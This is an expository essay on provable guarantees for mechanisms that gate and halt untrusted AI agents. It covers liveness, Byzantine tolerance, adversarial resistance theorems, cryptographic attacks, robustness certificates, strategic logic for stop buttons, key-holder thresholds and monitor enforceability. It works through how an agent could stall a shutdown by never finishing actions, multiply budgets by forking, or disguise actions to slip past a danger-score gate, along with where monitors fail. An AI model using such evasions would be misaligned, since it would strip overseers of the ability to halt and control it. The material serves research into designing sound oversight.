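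Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden generalise this into a formula. If the protocol normally tolerates any hostile share below 1/3, then after one contradiction it tolerates any share below 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. Repeating the step would give 19/27, but the need to keep finalising transactions caps the share at 2/3. An attacker with less than 5/9 of the servers can therefore cause at most one contradiction, and an attacker with less than 2/3 at most two. They prove that no protocol can improve on these figures.

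Recovery also requires messages to arrive within a known limit Δ\* during the procedure. This limit can be far longer than the ordinary Δ, lasting days or weeks instead of seconds or less. If they do arrive in time, the procedure undoes only transactions finalised within the previous 2Δ\*. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that without a limit like Δ\*, no protocol can bound how far back it may have to undo transactions.

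This suits a ledger better than a gate, because a ledger can reverse an entry but a gate cannot recall an email or restore a deleted database. To benefit from the theorem, the gate would have to hold irreversible actions until their approvals were more than 2Δ\* old, which few users would accept if Δ\* were a week.

The theorem also gives little protection against an attacker who only wants to stall the system. If four of nine servers are hostile and stay silent, the other five cannot form a quorum of six, so nothing gets approved. The silent servers sign nothing contradictory, so the procedure has nobody to remove. Until a first contradiction occurs, the system is guaranteed to keep working only if the attacker controls less than a third of the servers.

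### Liveness in working systems

In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues presented what they describe as the first method for machine-checked proofs of both safety and liveness for the running code of substantial distributed systems. One of their systems runs the same service on several servers. They proved that a client who keeps resending a request to it eventually gets a reply, provided that enough servers keep running and messages between them eventually arrive on time. They also proved by refinement that the code meets its specification, so the liveness theorem applies to the program and not just to a description of it. The theorem still needs the timing assumption, known as partial synchrony, because the 1985 impossibility result applies however the code is written.

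Ten years later, proofs of safety alone were still common. Coglio and McCarthy's *Formal Verification of Blockchain Nonforking*, for example, proves nonforking in a model that allows runs in which participants make no progress. They note that a liveness proof would require a more detailed model that allows fewer runs.

*A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, describes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 November 2020 that followed an unexpected kind of network fault. A cluster of three servers kept important configuration data consistent using Raft, a widely used consensus protocol. In Raft, the servers elect a leader, and nobody can write data during an election. When a network switch partly failed, node 1 could no longer reach node 3, the leader, but node 2 could still reach both.

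Node 1 treated the leader as unavailable and repeatedly started elections, voting for itself each time. Node 2 kept voting for node 3. The cluster accepted no new data until the switch recovered six minutes later.

Raft is usually described as available as long as a majority of servers are running and can communicate with each other and with clients. Nodes 2 and 3 met that condition throughout. But the cluster also needed the remaining server either to receive the leader's messages or to stop interfering, and the half-broken switch prevented both.

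Lianza and Snook first called this a Byzantine fault, but after comments from specialists they added that it was better described as an omission fault, in which messages go missing but no server sends false ones. Dwork and colleagues had shown in 1988 that three servers are enough to tolerate one with omission faults, so Cloudflare did not need the fourth server or the protection against false messages that a Byzantine fault would have required.

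The outage is still compatible with a liveness theorem under partial synchrony, because the cluster resumed work when the network stabilised after six minutes, as such a theorem would require. But Cloudflare's dashboard and API were impaired for 6 hours and 33 minutes. Two database clusters could not report through the blocked configuration store that they were healthy, so an automatic system promoted replacements. A defect then forced engineers to rebuild every copy of the data.

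### When the missing step belongs to a person

Some recent theorems about AI agents depend on a person, whose behaviour is not covered by assumptions about the network. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) considers an agent that a monitor halts when its behaviour drifts too far from an approved baseline. An automatic recovery loop deals with brief problems. If the problem persists, a registered person must decide whether to resume, permanently refuse the action or change the baseline. An Accountability Proof Block records the system's evidence, the person's decision and the person's digital signature over both.

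Fernandez proves four theorems about this design:

- Every halt ends in exactly one of two ways "within the protocol boundary": the recovery loop resumes the agent, or a valid signed block appears.
- Nobody can change a signed decision without invalidating the signature, so the signer cannot later disown it.
- An attacker who controls the agent's software but holds no registered person's private key cannot produce a valid block.
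- The system finishes assembling the evidence within a time proportional to the size of the baseline and the agent's record.

The second and third follow from the security of the signature scheme. The first resembles a liveness theorem because it appears to establish that every halt is eventually resolved. Its proof divides halts into brief and persistent ones. In a persistent halt, the system cannot change its own baseline, so only a person's decision can restart the agent. The system can assemble the evidence in finite time. The decisive step is the claim that, given the evidence and a person with a valid key, a signed block "is produced".

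A registered person can hold a key and never sign. In one possible run, the agent halts, the system assembles the evidence, and the only registered person is on a long flight. The protocol allows this run, which never produces a block. To exclude it, the proof must assume that a registered person eventually signs, which for persistent halts is the conclusion itself. Fernandez excludes cases such as an unreachable signing device or a registry that has stopped working, but the proof also needs a willing and reachable person. The fourth theorem does not guarantee a signature, because its time limit covers only the evidence.

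The argument does support a valuable safety property. A persistently halted agent does not resume without a valid signature, however long the person takes.

The experiment offered in support of the first theorem could not have revealed the problem, because it never included a person who was asleep, undecided or out of reach. Over ten simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the agent halted 3,812 times. The recovery loop resolved 2,012 of these halts, and signed blocks resolved the remaining 1,800. But an automatic rule made the decisions for the only registered "person", and under the default settings it resumed the agent all 1,800 times.

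A block can also be rejected because the person signing it is too slow. To protect against old messages, the verifier accepts a block only if its evidence is recent, and the experiments that tested this check set the limit at 300 seconds. At that setting, someone who thinks for ten minutes before signing produces an invalid block, and the system has to assemble fresh evidence. A deployment would need a longer limit or a way to renew the evidence. Fernandez also allows designs that require several signatures, which are harder for an attacker to capture but need several people to be reachable.

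Adding a timeout would make the first theorem true without assuming anything about people. If nobody signed within a day, the system would permanently refuse the action. Given a working clock, every persistent halt would then end in a signature or an automatic refusal. This would change the protocol, because Fernandez reserves refusals for people. It would also be a poor choice where leaving the action undone is dangerous.

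### Leaving liveness out

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates the two kinds of guarantee more clearly. It covers agents that can rewrite their own code, split into several successors or return to an earlier version. If an agent with a budget of 100 units creates two successors and each inherits its permissions, the pair can spend 200. Zhu and Wang prevent this with a ledger outside the agents' control. A component called a broker checks the ledger before any protected action takes effect.

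Six safety results follow from ten stated assumptions, including complete mediation and a ledger whose records nobody can rewrite. One result is that the successors' combined budgets can never exceed what their predecessor had left. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in one indivisible step, so a crash cannot leave both active.

None of these results requires a limit on message delays. If the network fails or evidence is missing, the system refuses the action or keeps the new version in quarantine. A successor that meets every requirement might therefore wait forever. Zhu and Wang place its eventual activation outside their results, stating that it would also require messages to arrive, evidence to remain valid and storage to be available. An operator who wants assurance that upgrades will go through needs a separate argument.

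Their treatment of revocation is particularly useful for stopping agents. Once the ledger records that an operator has revoked an agent's authority, the broker refuses every protected action by that agent or its descendants. The operator doesn't have to find and shut down each running copy, which would require a liveness proof. An action that the broker admitted before the revocation can still take effect afterwards, as with the half-finished payments in the gate. The revocation also has to reach the ledger, and if the ledger runs on several servers, they have to reach consensus before the revocation takes effect.

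## What does an adversarial resistance theorem establish?

The proof that four servers can tolerate one hostile member holds whatever messages that member sends. This makes it an adversarial resistance theorem, and all such theorems share one form:

For every attacker *a* in a class *A*, every run of the mechanism with *a* satisfies the property *P*.

An adversarial resistance theorem covers every attacker in a specified class, whereas a test covers only the attackers somebody tried. The designer fixes the mechanism first, so the class includes attackers who have studied its design and planned around it.

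Compiler researchers use the same form. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) defines a piece of a program as "robustly satisfying" a property if the property holds whatever other code, including hostile code, runs alongside it. *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018) gives the example of a cash-withdrawal function that should ask for a PIN before paying out more than 10 euros. The function seems safe when read alone. But hostile machine code can set a larger amount and jump past the check to the instructions for small withdrawals, so the function has the property but does not robustly satisfy it.

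### The attacker class and the property

A theorem is stronger if the attacker class *A* includes more attackers or the property *P* rules out more outcomes. A designer can make almost any gate "provably secure" by choosing a class of attackers who send nothing, or a property as weak as "the gate is always in one of its three modes".

An adversarial resistance theorem establishes nothing about attackers outside *A*. The theorem about the gate covers an agent that can send any action at any time, but not one that can edit the count *n*. The theorem is true whether an agent that can edit *n* could do no harm or could defeat the gate in one step.

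The choice of *P* matters just as much, because a proof that no agent can break the gate's rules does not show that the rules stay secret. Suppose the gate refuses payments above a secret limit. An agent can find the limit without breaking any rule by sending larger and larger payments until the gate refuses one. To state that the limit stays secret, the designer has to compare runs with different limits and require that the agent observes the same thing in each. Abate and colleagues explain that protecting properties of single runs requires keeping the attacker from corrupting the program's internal data, while protecting secrecy also requires hiding that data.

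One system may need several theorems, each for a different attacker. *SAGE* (2026), a design for controlling high-impact generative AI, considers three: an outsider who can only send requests at a limited rate, someone who can read and replace stored records, and a compromised component inside the system. The result about stored records assumes secure hashing and signatures, while the result about compromised components assumes that the design gives them no path to an authorised state. None of the results covers stolen model weights, tampering during training, or tricking the people authorised to give approval.

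### A component that may output anything

The simplest way to deal with an untrusted AI model is to assume nothing about how it chooses its actions. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, represent the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value its output type allows, so the proof has to hold for every such value. Program verification specialists call this unconstrained choice of value "havoc".

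For the gate, let an agent be any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action to send. The agent also decides when each admitted action finishes, and it may use randomness, unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the gate's code. The earlier proof that no action takes effect once the gate is Closed already covers every such agent, including AI models that nobody has built yet. The proof shows that each row of the table preserves the invariant "if the mode is Closed, then *n* = 0", and it makes no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions or when it lets them finish.

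*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model in the same way and argues that this is the strongest position a method can take if it ignores the model's internals. A probabilistic description of the model might support statements about its average behaviour, but the paper regards these as extra reassurance, not a substitute.

This approach restricts *P* to properties of actions and states that the gate can recognise. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, for example, because an email containing a lie can be the same type of action as an honest one. The class also assumes that the agent acts only through the interface, a condition called complete mediation.

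### An attacker who controls the network

An attacker may control the network that carries an operator's commands to the gate. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defined the standard attacker for this setting. This attacker can intercept, alter and replay any message, and is also a legitimate user who can exchange messages with everyone else. Anyone can encrypt a message for a given user, but the attacker cannot break the encryption, so only that user can decrypt it.

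In one example, Ann sends Ben a secret *M* as lock(Ben, *M*), which only Ben can unlock. Ben confirms by replying with lock(Ann, *M*), which only Ann can unlock. An attacker, Zed, can intercept Ann's message and send it to Ben under his own name. Ben then follows the protocol and replies with lock(Zed, *M*), which Zed can unlock.

Putting the sender's name inside the lock fixes this. Ann sends lock(Ben, *M* + "Ann"), and Ben replies with lock(Ann, *M* + "Ben"). If Zed forwards Ann's message as his own, Ben sees that the name inside is not Zed's. Dolev and Yao proved that this version keeps *M* secret from every attacker in their class.

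Adding a second layer of encryption makes the protocol insecure again. Ann now sends lock(Ben, lock(Ben, *M*) + "Ann"), and Ben replies with lock(Ann, lock(Ann, *M*) + "Ben"). Zed can attack as follows:

1. He copies Ben's reply, which has the form lock(Ann, *K*), where *K* is lock(Ann, *M*) + "Ben".
2. He starts his own conversation with Ann, using *K* as the secret. He adds his name to lock(Ann, *K*) and locks the result for Ann. He can do this without knowing *K*.
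3. Ann unlocks both layers and replies with *K* locked for Zed. He unlocks it, removes Ben's name and is left with lock(Ann, *M*).
4. He repeats the trick with *M* as the secret, and Ann's reply gives him *M*.

In the secure version, which has only one layer of encryption, Zed would have to know *M* to encrypt it alongside his own name. A proof is useful because few designers would expect an extra layer of encryption to cause a leak.

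Dolev and Yao show that a protocol that uses only locking and unlocking, without names, is secure if and only if the first message is locked and every reply is balanced. A reply is balanced if a user who unlocks something with their own key also locks it with that key again. Ben's reply in the first example is not balanced, because he unlocks *M* with his key and then locks it only for the other person.

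The proof that the test is sufficient uses an invariant. Zed can lock things for anyone, unlock things meant for him, and get other users to apply their replies to messages he chooses. If every reply is balanced, then every combination of these operations, however long, is also balanced with respect to every user except Zed. To expose a secret locked for Ben, Zed would need a combination that unlocks with Ben's key and never locks with it, and no balanced combination does that.

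Software now carries out such proofs for real programs. *Symbolic Parallel Composition for Multi-language Protocol Verification* (Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati, 2025) analyses machine code from TinySSH and WireGuard, two programs that set up encrypted connections. It proves that each party is really communicating with the other and that past messages stay secret even if someone later steals the long-term keys.

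A Dolev–Yao attacker can draw only the conclusions that the model's rules allow, and those rules may leave out things a real attacker can do easily. Nasrabadi and colleagues describe a program that attaches a message's length to the message before encrypting both. Unless the model has a rule for separating the two, the modelled attacker cannot recover the message even with the key.

The assumption of perfect cryptography can also be false. In their proof, Wang and colleagues assume that a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, never gives two different files the same fingerprint. But there are more possible files than fingerprints of any fixed length, so some files must share one. Cryptographers instead assume that no attacker with limited computing power can find such a pair in a feasible amount of time.

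### An attacker with limited computing power

In this class, the attacker may run any algorithm, including a randomised one, but only for a limited time. It might still guess a key by luck, so the theorem limits its probability of success, which cryptographers call its advantage. (For some goals, they subtract the probability of succeeding by blind guessing.)

The usual proof is a reduction, which turns any attacker that defeats the mechanism into an algorithm that solves a problem believed to be hard. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists.

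Suppose a company runs *N* gates, and each one obeys commands signed with its own secret key. The attacker *a* wins if it forges a signed command for any of them. The hard problem is to forge a signature for one given key. The reduction constructs an algorithm *b* for that problem:

1. *b* receives a public key without the matching secret key.
2. It sets up a simulated company with *N* gates, assigns the given key to one of them at random and creates the other keys itself.
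3. It runs *a* against this company. If *a* asks to see genuine signed commands, *b* signs them with its own keys or, for the given key, asks the key's owner to sign. The standard definition of a forgery allows this and counts only signatures on new messages.
4. If *a* forges a command for the chosen gate, *b* has solved its problem.

All the keys look alike to *a*, so a successful forgery is for the chosen gate with probability 1/*N*. Therefore

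Adv(*a*, company) ≤ *N* × Adv(*b*, one key),

and *b* takes only slightly longer to run than *a*.

The factor *N* can make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose that no feasible algorithm can forge a signature for one key with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. With 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the theorem limits the attacker's chance to 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If each gate used a fresh key for each of 2²⁰ commands, there would be 2⁴⁰ keys, and the bound would be 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 1. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, since every probability is at most 1.

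The mechanism may be much harder to defeat than a loose bound shows, since a loose bound does not imply that an attack exists. The designer can also compensate for the looseness by using a stronger signature scheme. If the bound for one key is 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound for 2⁴⁰ keys is 2⁻⁸⁸, which is negligible. But the hardness of the problem is still an assumption. If somebody finds a fast way to forge signatures, the inequality still holds, but its right-hand side is no longer small.

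Designers would like to do the simpler Dolev–Yao proof and then extend its conclusion to this more realistic attacker. Nasrabadi and colleagues note that theorems that allow this exist but require many conditions that real programs seldom meet. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024) extends the compiler researchers' idea of robustness to attackers with limited computing power.

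### An attacker who may change an input slightly

Some gates use a neural network to classify their inputs, for example to detect harmful images. An attacker can often change the classification by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a theorem that no change up to a given size alters the network's classification of a particular input.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a certificate that works for any classifier. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each pixel. If the classifier gives the leading answer with probability at least *p* > ½ under this noise, and we treat all other answers as one alternative, the smoothed decision cannot change within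 a radius of

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. The radius is a Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker could change one pixel by 163, or a thousand pixels by 5 each, and stay within this radius.

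The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. Suppose the attacker shifts the image by a distance *d*. Among all classifiers that give the leading answer with probability *p* around the original image, the one that loses most from the shift divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to it. This follows from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. After the shift, this classifier gives the leading answer with probability

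Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

which is above ½ exactly when *d* < σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*). In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61, so the answer survives. A shift of 0.7 could lower it to about 0.45. Because this worst classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from *p* and σ alone.

In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified figure was 12%.

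The certificate also covers only the ideal smoothed classifier. The actual program takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can push an image towards a tie and make the program abstain often, even within the certified radius. A gate that refuses whenever its classifier abstains would stay safe but block legitimate requests.

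Other methods analyse the network itself. They start with each input's allowed range and calculate the range of each neuron, layer by layer. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose a network computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range of the sum is 0 to 2, although the sum never exceeds 1. If the tool treats negative and positive *x* separately, one term is always 0 in each case, and the tool finds the exact range of 0 to 1. The best tools combine such splitting with more precise bounds.

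Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed in July 2026. Each task was to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150, and the organisers then rescaled the points so that every set of tasks had equal weight. These were the top four in the main track:

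| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code to their instructions. It came within 3% of the winner.

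The largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues give has 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, had two or three layers. Accuracy is also still lower when robustness must be proved. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, but was both correct and provably robust on only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by at most 2 out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds, so some of those images may be robust even though this wasn't proved.

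### What a small-perturbation guarantee leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that the decision stays the same near a given input, but not that the decision is correct. If an attacker has already altered an image and the network misclassifies it, the wrong answer can be certified too. A classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiably robust everywhere, even though it is useless. The usual certificates also don't cover rotated or shifted images, or backdoors planted during training.

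*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical settings and as a way to end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. The test is informative when a model fails it, because a network that changes its decision after an invisible change to its input is an unreliable filter. But a certificate shows little about an attacker who can make large changes.

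Large changes to the input are normal for a gate that reads text, because someone who writes a malicious email chooses every word and has no reason to stay close to a harmless original. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition deals with language, including questions about whether a chatbot is human. The designers rephrased each question automatically, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of numbers, and drew a box around them. The tools had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover phrasings that fall outside the box.

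*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves another theorem of this type, for agents that use tools. A gate blocks an action if its danger score is too high, and the designer sets the threshold using examples from people who were not trying to evade the gate. An attacker with a limited budget then disguises its actions. Suppose a task has 10 steps and the designer wants at most 0.05 expected unsafe actions. The gate can then have a 0.005 chance of missing an unsafe action at each step. If the disguise can add at most 0.002 to that chance, setting the threshold for 0.003 restores the guarantee. The designer needs a proven limit on what the disguise can add, and the method fails if that limit is 0.005 or more.

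### What the operator can bring about

The theorems so far show that an attacker cannot make something bad happen. An operator also wants to be able to bring about good outcomes despite the attacker, and in particular to halt the agent whatever it does. This ability is a strategic property, which combines liveness with adversarial resistance.

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced ATL, a notation for such properties. The formula ⟨⟨*G*⟩⟩◇*Q* means that the players in group *G* have a strategy that eventually leads to *Q*, whatever the other players do. A strategy is a rule that chooses the group's next move from the history so far. The formula requires *Q* to happen in every run if *G* is empty, but only in some run if *G* contains every player.

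Consider the gate with one action in progress, and suppose that the agent decides whether its action ever finishes. The last column adds an Abort step, which lets the gate cancel an unfinished action after a stop:

| Claim | Formula | Original gate | Gate with Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt eventually happens | ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩◇Closed | false | false |
| A halt is possible if everyone cooperates | ⟨⟨operator, gate, agent⟩⟩◇Closed | true | true |
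| The operator and the gate can bring about a halt whatever the agent does | ⟨⟨operator, gate⟩⟩◇Closed | false | true |

"A halt eventually happens" is false for both gates because the operator may never press stop. It would also be an undesirable property, since a useful agent should be able to keep working. The claim about cooperation is too weak because it holds even if the agent can refuse to halt. Alur and colleagues make the same distinction for processors that share memory. An ordinary "it is possible" formula means only that a processor can reach the memory if the others help, while the ATL formula means that it can reach the memory whatever the others do.

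A model checker can decide the strategic claim by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the agent takes turns with the operator and gate, which together make one move per turn. The search starts with Closed. It adds Stopping with *n* = 0, because the gate can close from there. It then adds Open with *n* = 0 when it is the operator's turn, because the operator can press stop before the agent starts anything. In the original gate, the search ends there, because only the agent can lower the count from Stopping with *n* = 1, and it can decline. The operator can therefore force a halt only when nothing is in progress.

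With Abort, the search adds every remaining state. The operator presses stop, the gate cancels the *n* unfinished actions one by one and then closes, which takes *n* + 2 turns. The result still depends on the operator and gate getting their turns. Alur and colleagues handle this with a fairness assumption about the scheduler, which decides who moves next. This assumption is easier to defend than assuming the agent will let its actions finish.

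The set of possible runs does not determine whether one side can force an outcome. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable *x* and its environment sets a variable *y*. If the environment sees each new *x* before choosing *y*, it can keep the two equal forever, but it cannot guarantee this if both choose at the same moment. The possible runs are the same in both cases. A model of a stop button therefore has to specify whether the agent can see the operator's move before making its own.

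An adversarial resistance theorem also has to specify what the operator can see. Suppose an agent is running on one of two servers, and the operator can cut the power to only one of them. Some move halts the agent in either case, but an operator who doesn't know which server it is on has no strategy that is sure to work. Basic ATL assumes that every player sees the full state. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) notes that researchers define different types of strategy according to what the players can observe and remember. Alur and colleagues showed that when players have only partial information, no algorithm can decide in general whether an ATL formula holds.

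A strategic theorem does not assume that the operator will act. Fernandez's theorem about halted agents assumes that a registered person eventually signs. The claim that a registered person *can* resolve every halt, whatever the agent does, would not need that assumption and would hold even while that person was unavailable.

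## Can a mechanism be both hard to defeat and sure to keep working?

Suppose a designer deletes the Admit row from the gate's table, so that the gate refuses every action. Whatever the agent sends, no action can take effect once the gate is Closed, and every stop leads to Closed because no action is ever in progress to delay it. Judged only by these two claims, this useless gate is better than the original, which an agent can keep in Stopping forever with an action that never ends.

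Those claims don't cover another property an operator needs: if the agent sends a permitted action while the gate is Open, the action eventually takes effect. This is a liveness property too, and every extra reason for refusing an action makes the property harder to prove.

The two goals conflict most when part of the gate breaks. A fail-closed gate refuses actions whenever a component fails or cannot decide, whereas a fail-open gate lets them through. Fail-closed is usually safer, because an attacker could crash a fail-open gate and then send a forbidden payment. But crashing a fail-closed gate halts every payment the company makes, and this denial of service may be all the attacker wants. Sometimes the attacker can cause refusals without crashing anything, for instance by making a smoothed image classifier abstain. A theorem that a gate fails closed therefore describes what happens during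 an outage, but doesn't limit how often an attacker can cause one.

### How many key-holders should it take?

Designers can calculate the trade-off exactly when permission depends on signatures. Suppose a halted agent resumes only if *k* of *n* key-holders sign. An attacker who controls *k* of them can force a resumption. To block one, the attacker must leave fewer than *k* holders who will sign. If *b* holders refuse, that means *n* − *b* < *k*, so *b* must be at least *n* − *k* + 1. With five holders, the numbers are:

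| Signatures required (*k*) | Corrupt holders needed to force a resumption | Corrupt holders needed to block one | Most corrupt holders who can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The number of holders needed to force and the number needed to block always add up to *n* + 1, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. To resist both attacks by *f* corrupt holders, the designer needs *k* ≥ *f* + 1 and *k* ≤ *n* − *f*. A *k* that satisfies both exists only if *f* + 1 ≤ *n* − *f*, which means *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. If *n* is exactly 2*f* + 1, the only choice is *k* = *f* + 1, a bare majority.

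Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, reached the same number for a related problem. His method divides a secret key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. With five pieces and *k* = 3, if the owner loses two pieces and a thief copies two of the other three, the owner can still recover the key and the thief cannot. Shamir warned that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that can "paralyze the activities of the group".

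In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, and the association had to run the election again, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the new election, they required only two of the three trustees. This allows the count to proceed if one key is lost, but it also allows two trustees to collude to decrypt votes.

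An honest holder who loses a key or is on a long flight blocks a resumption just as much as a corrupt one who refuses. If *s* holders are corrupt and *a* honest ones are unavailable, the designer needs *k* ≥ *s* + 1 and *k* ≤ *n* − *s* − *a*, so *n* must be at least 2*s* + *a* + 1. With one corrupt holder and two honest ones unavailable, the minimum is five holders, and *k* must then be 2. An honest holder whom an attacker can trick into signing counts as corrupt in this calculation.

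Some schemes combine the holders' contributions into a single signature, which gives a corrupt holder another way to block it, by sending a contribution that spoils the result. Designers therefore need to prove both that fewer than *k* holders cannot produce a signature and that corrupt holders cannot stop the others from producing one. Shoup's *Practical Threshold Signatures* presents a scheme with both properties, assuming that the mathematical problem behind RSA encryption is hard.

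A group of three key-holders can tolerate one corrupt member, but servers that must agree over an unreliable network need four to do the same, because any two groups large enough to decide must share an honest member. Key-holders deciding whether to sign "resume" don't need this overlap, because if too few sign, the agent stays halted and no rival decision can take effect.

The danger returns if holders can also sign a permanent refusal and several copies of the gate act on the signatures separately. In a two-out-of-three scheme, both decisions could get two signatures if a corrupt holder signs both while one honest holder signs "resume" and the other signs "refuse". *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) notes that, with a suitable system of public keys, agreement is possible with any corrupt minority, not just one below a third, if every message arrives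 within a known time.

Stopping the agent can require fewer signatures than resuming it. If any one of five holders can stop the agent and three must sign to resume it, an attacker would have to control all five to prevent a stop. But a single corrupt holder could stop the agent again every time the others resumed it, until they revoked that holder's key. This arrangement makes sense if a needless halt does much less harm than a missed one.

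### What can a monitor enforce?

Even a gate that never breaks and has no corrupt operators can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it if it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof relies on how little a monitor of this kind can see:

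- It sees only the current run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different runs, such as keeping a payment limit secret.
- It cannot see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop the program, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show up by some definite moment.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller act.

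A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce "the gate closes within ten seconds of a stop", because the deadline will still pass if it terminates the program. If the deadline is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a terminated program takes no further steps. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

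Schneider also points out that a monitor which enforces a stricter rule enforces the original one too. A monitor that permits no runs at all, which is the gate without its Admit row, therefore counts as enforcing the rule. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, gives a definition that excludes this monitor. It requires a monitor to be sound, so that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it preserves the effect of any run that already obeyed the rule. A gate that refuses everything is sound but not transparent, unless the rule forbids everything.

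The same paper studies edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own, as well as terminate the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) had introduced them two years earlier. Suppose every payment must end with an entry in an audit log. A monitor that can only terminate the program must either block the payment immediately or let it through with no guarantee that the agent will write the entry later. An edit automaton can hold the payment back while making it appear to the agent that it has gone through. When the agent writes the log entry, the monitor releases the payment and the entry together.

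This allows edit automata to enforce some liveness properties, including "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any rule for which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The proof assumes that the monitor can check whether each beginning is valid and that doing nothing is allowed. Whenever the run so far is valid, the monitor can safely release every action it has been holding.

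The method fails for the rule "whoever opens a resource must eventually close it". A program might open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3 and so on. It eventually closes every resource, so this endless run obeys the rule. But at least one resource is always open after the first step, so the monitor can never release the actions it has held back.

An edit automaton may enforce a liveness property without getting the desired action done. If the agent in the payment example never writes the log entry, the monitor never releases the payment, and the rule holds because no payment has been made. The monitor could write the entry itself, but only if it has the necessary information and access. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because, for example, it lacks secret keys. They also note that a monitor cannot withhold an email and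 let the agent continue as if it had been sent when the agent needs the reply to continue.

Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce all their separate rules, which is convenient for proving safety. But together the rules may forbid every useful action, even if no single rule does. In *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, Katz (2020) describes a neural network that chooses between two actions, A and B. A safety rule forbids A for certain inputs. A second rule, meant to make the network try alternatives, forbids B once the network has chosen it three times in a row. If those inputs keep arriving, the network chooses B three times, and then the rules forbid both actions.

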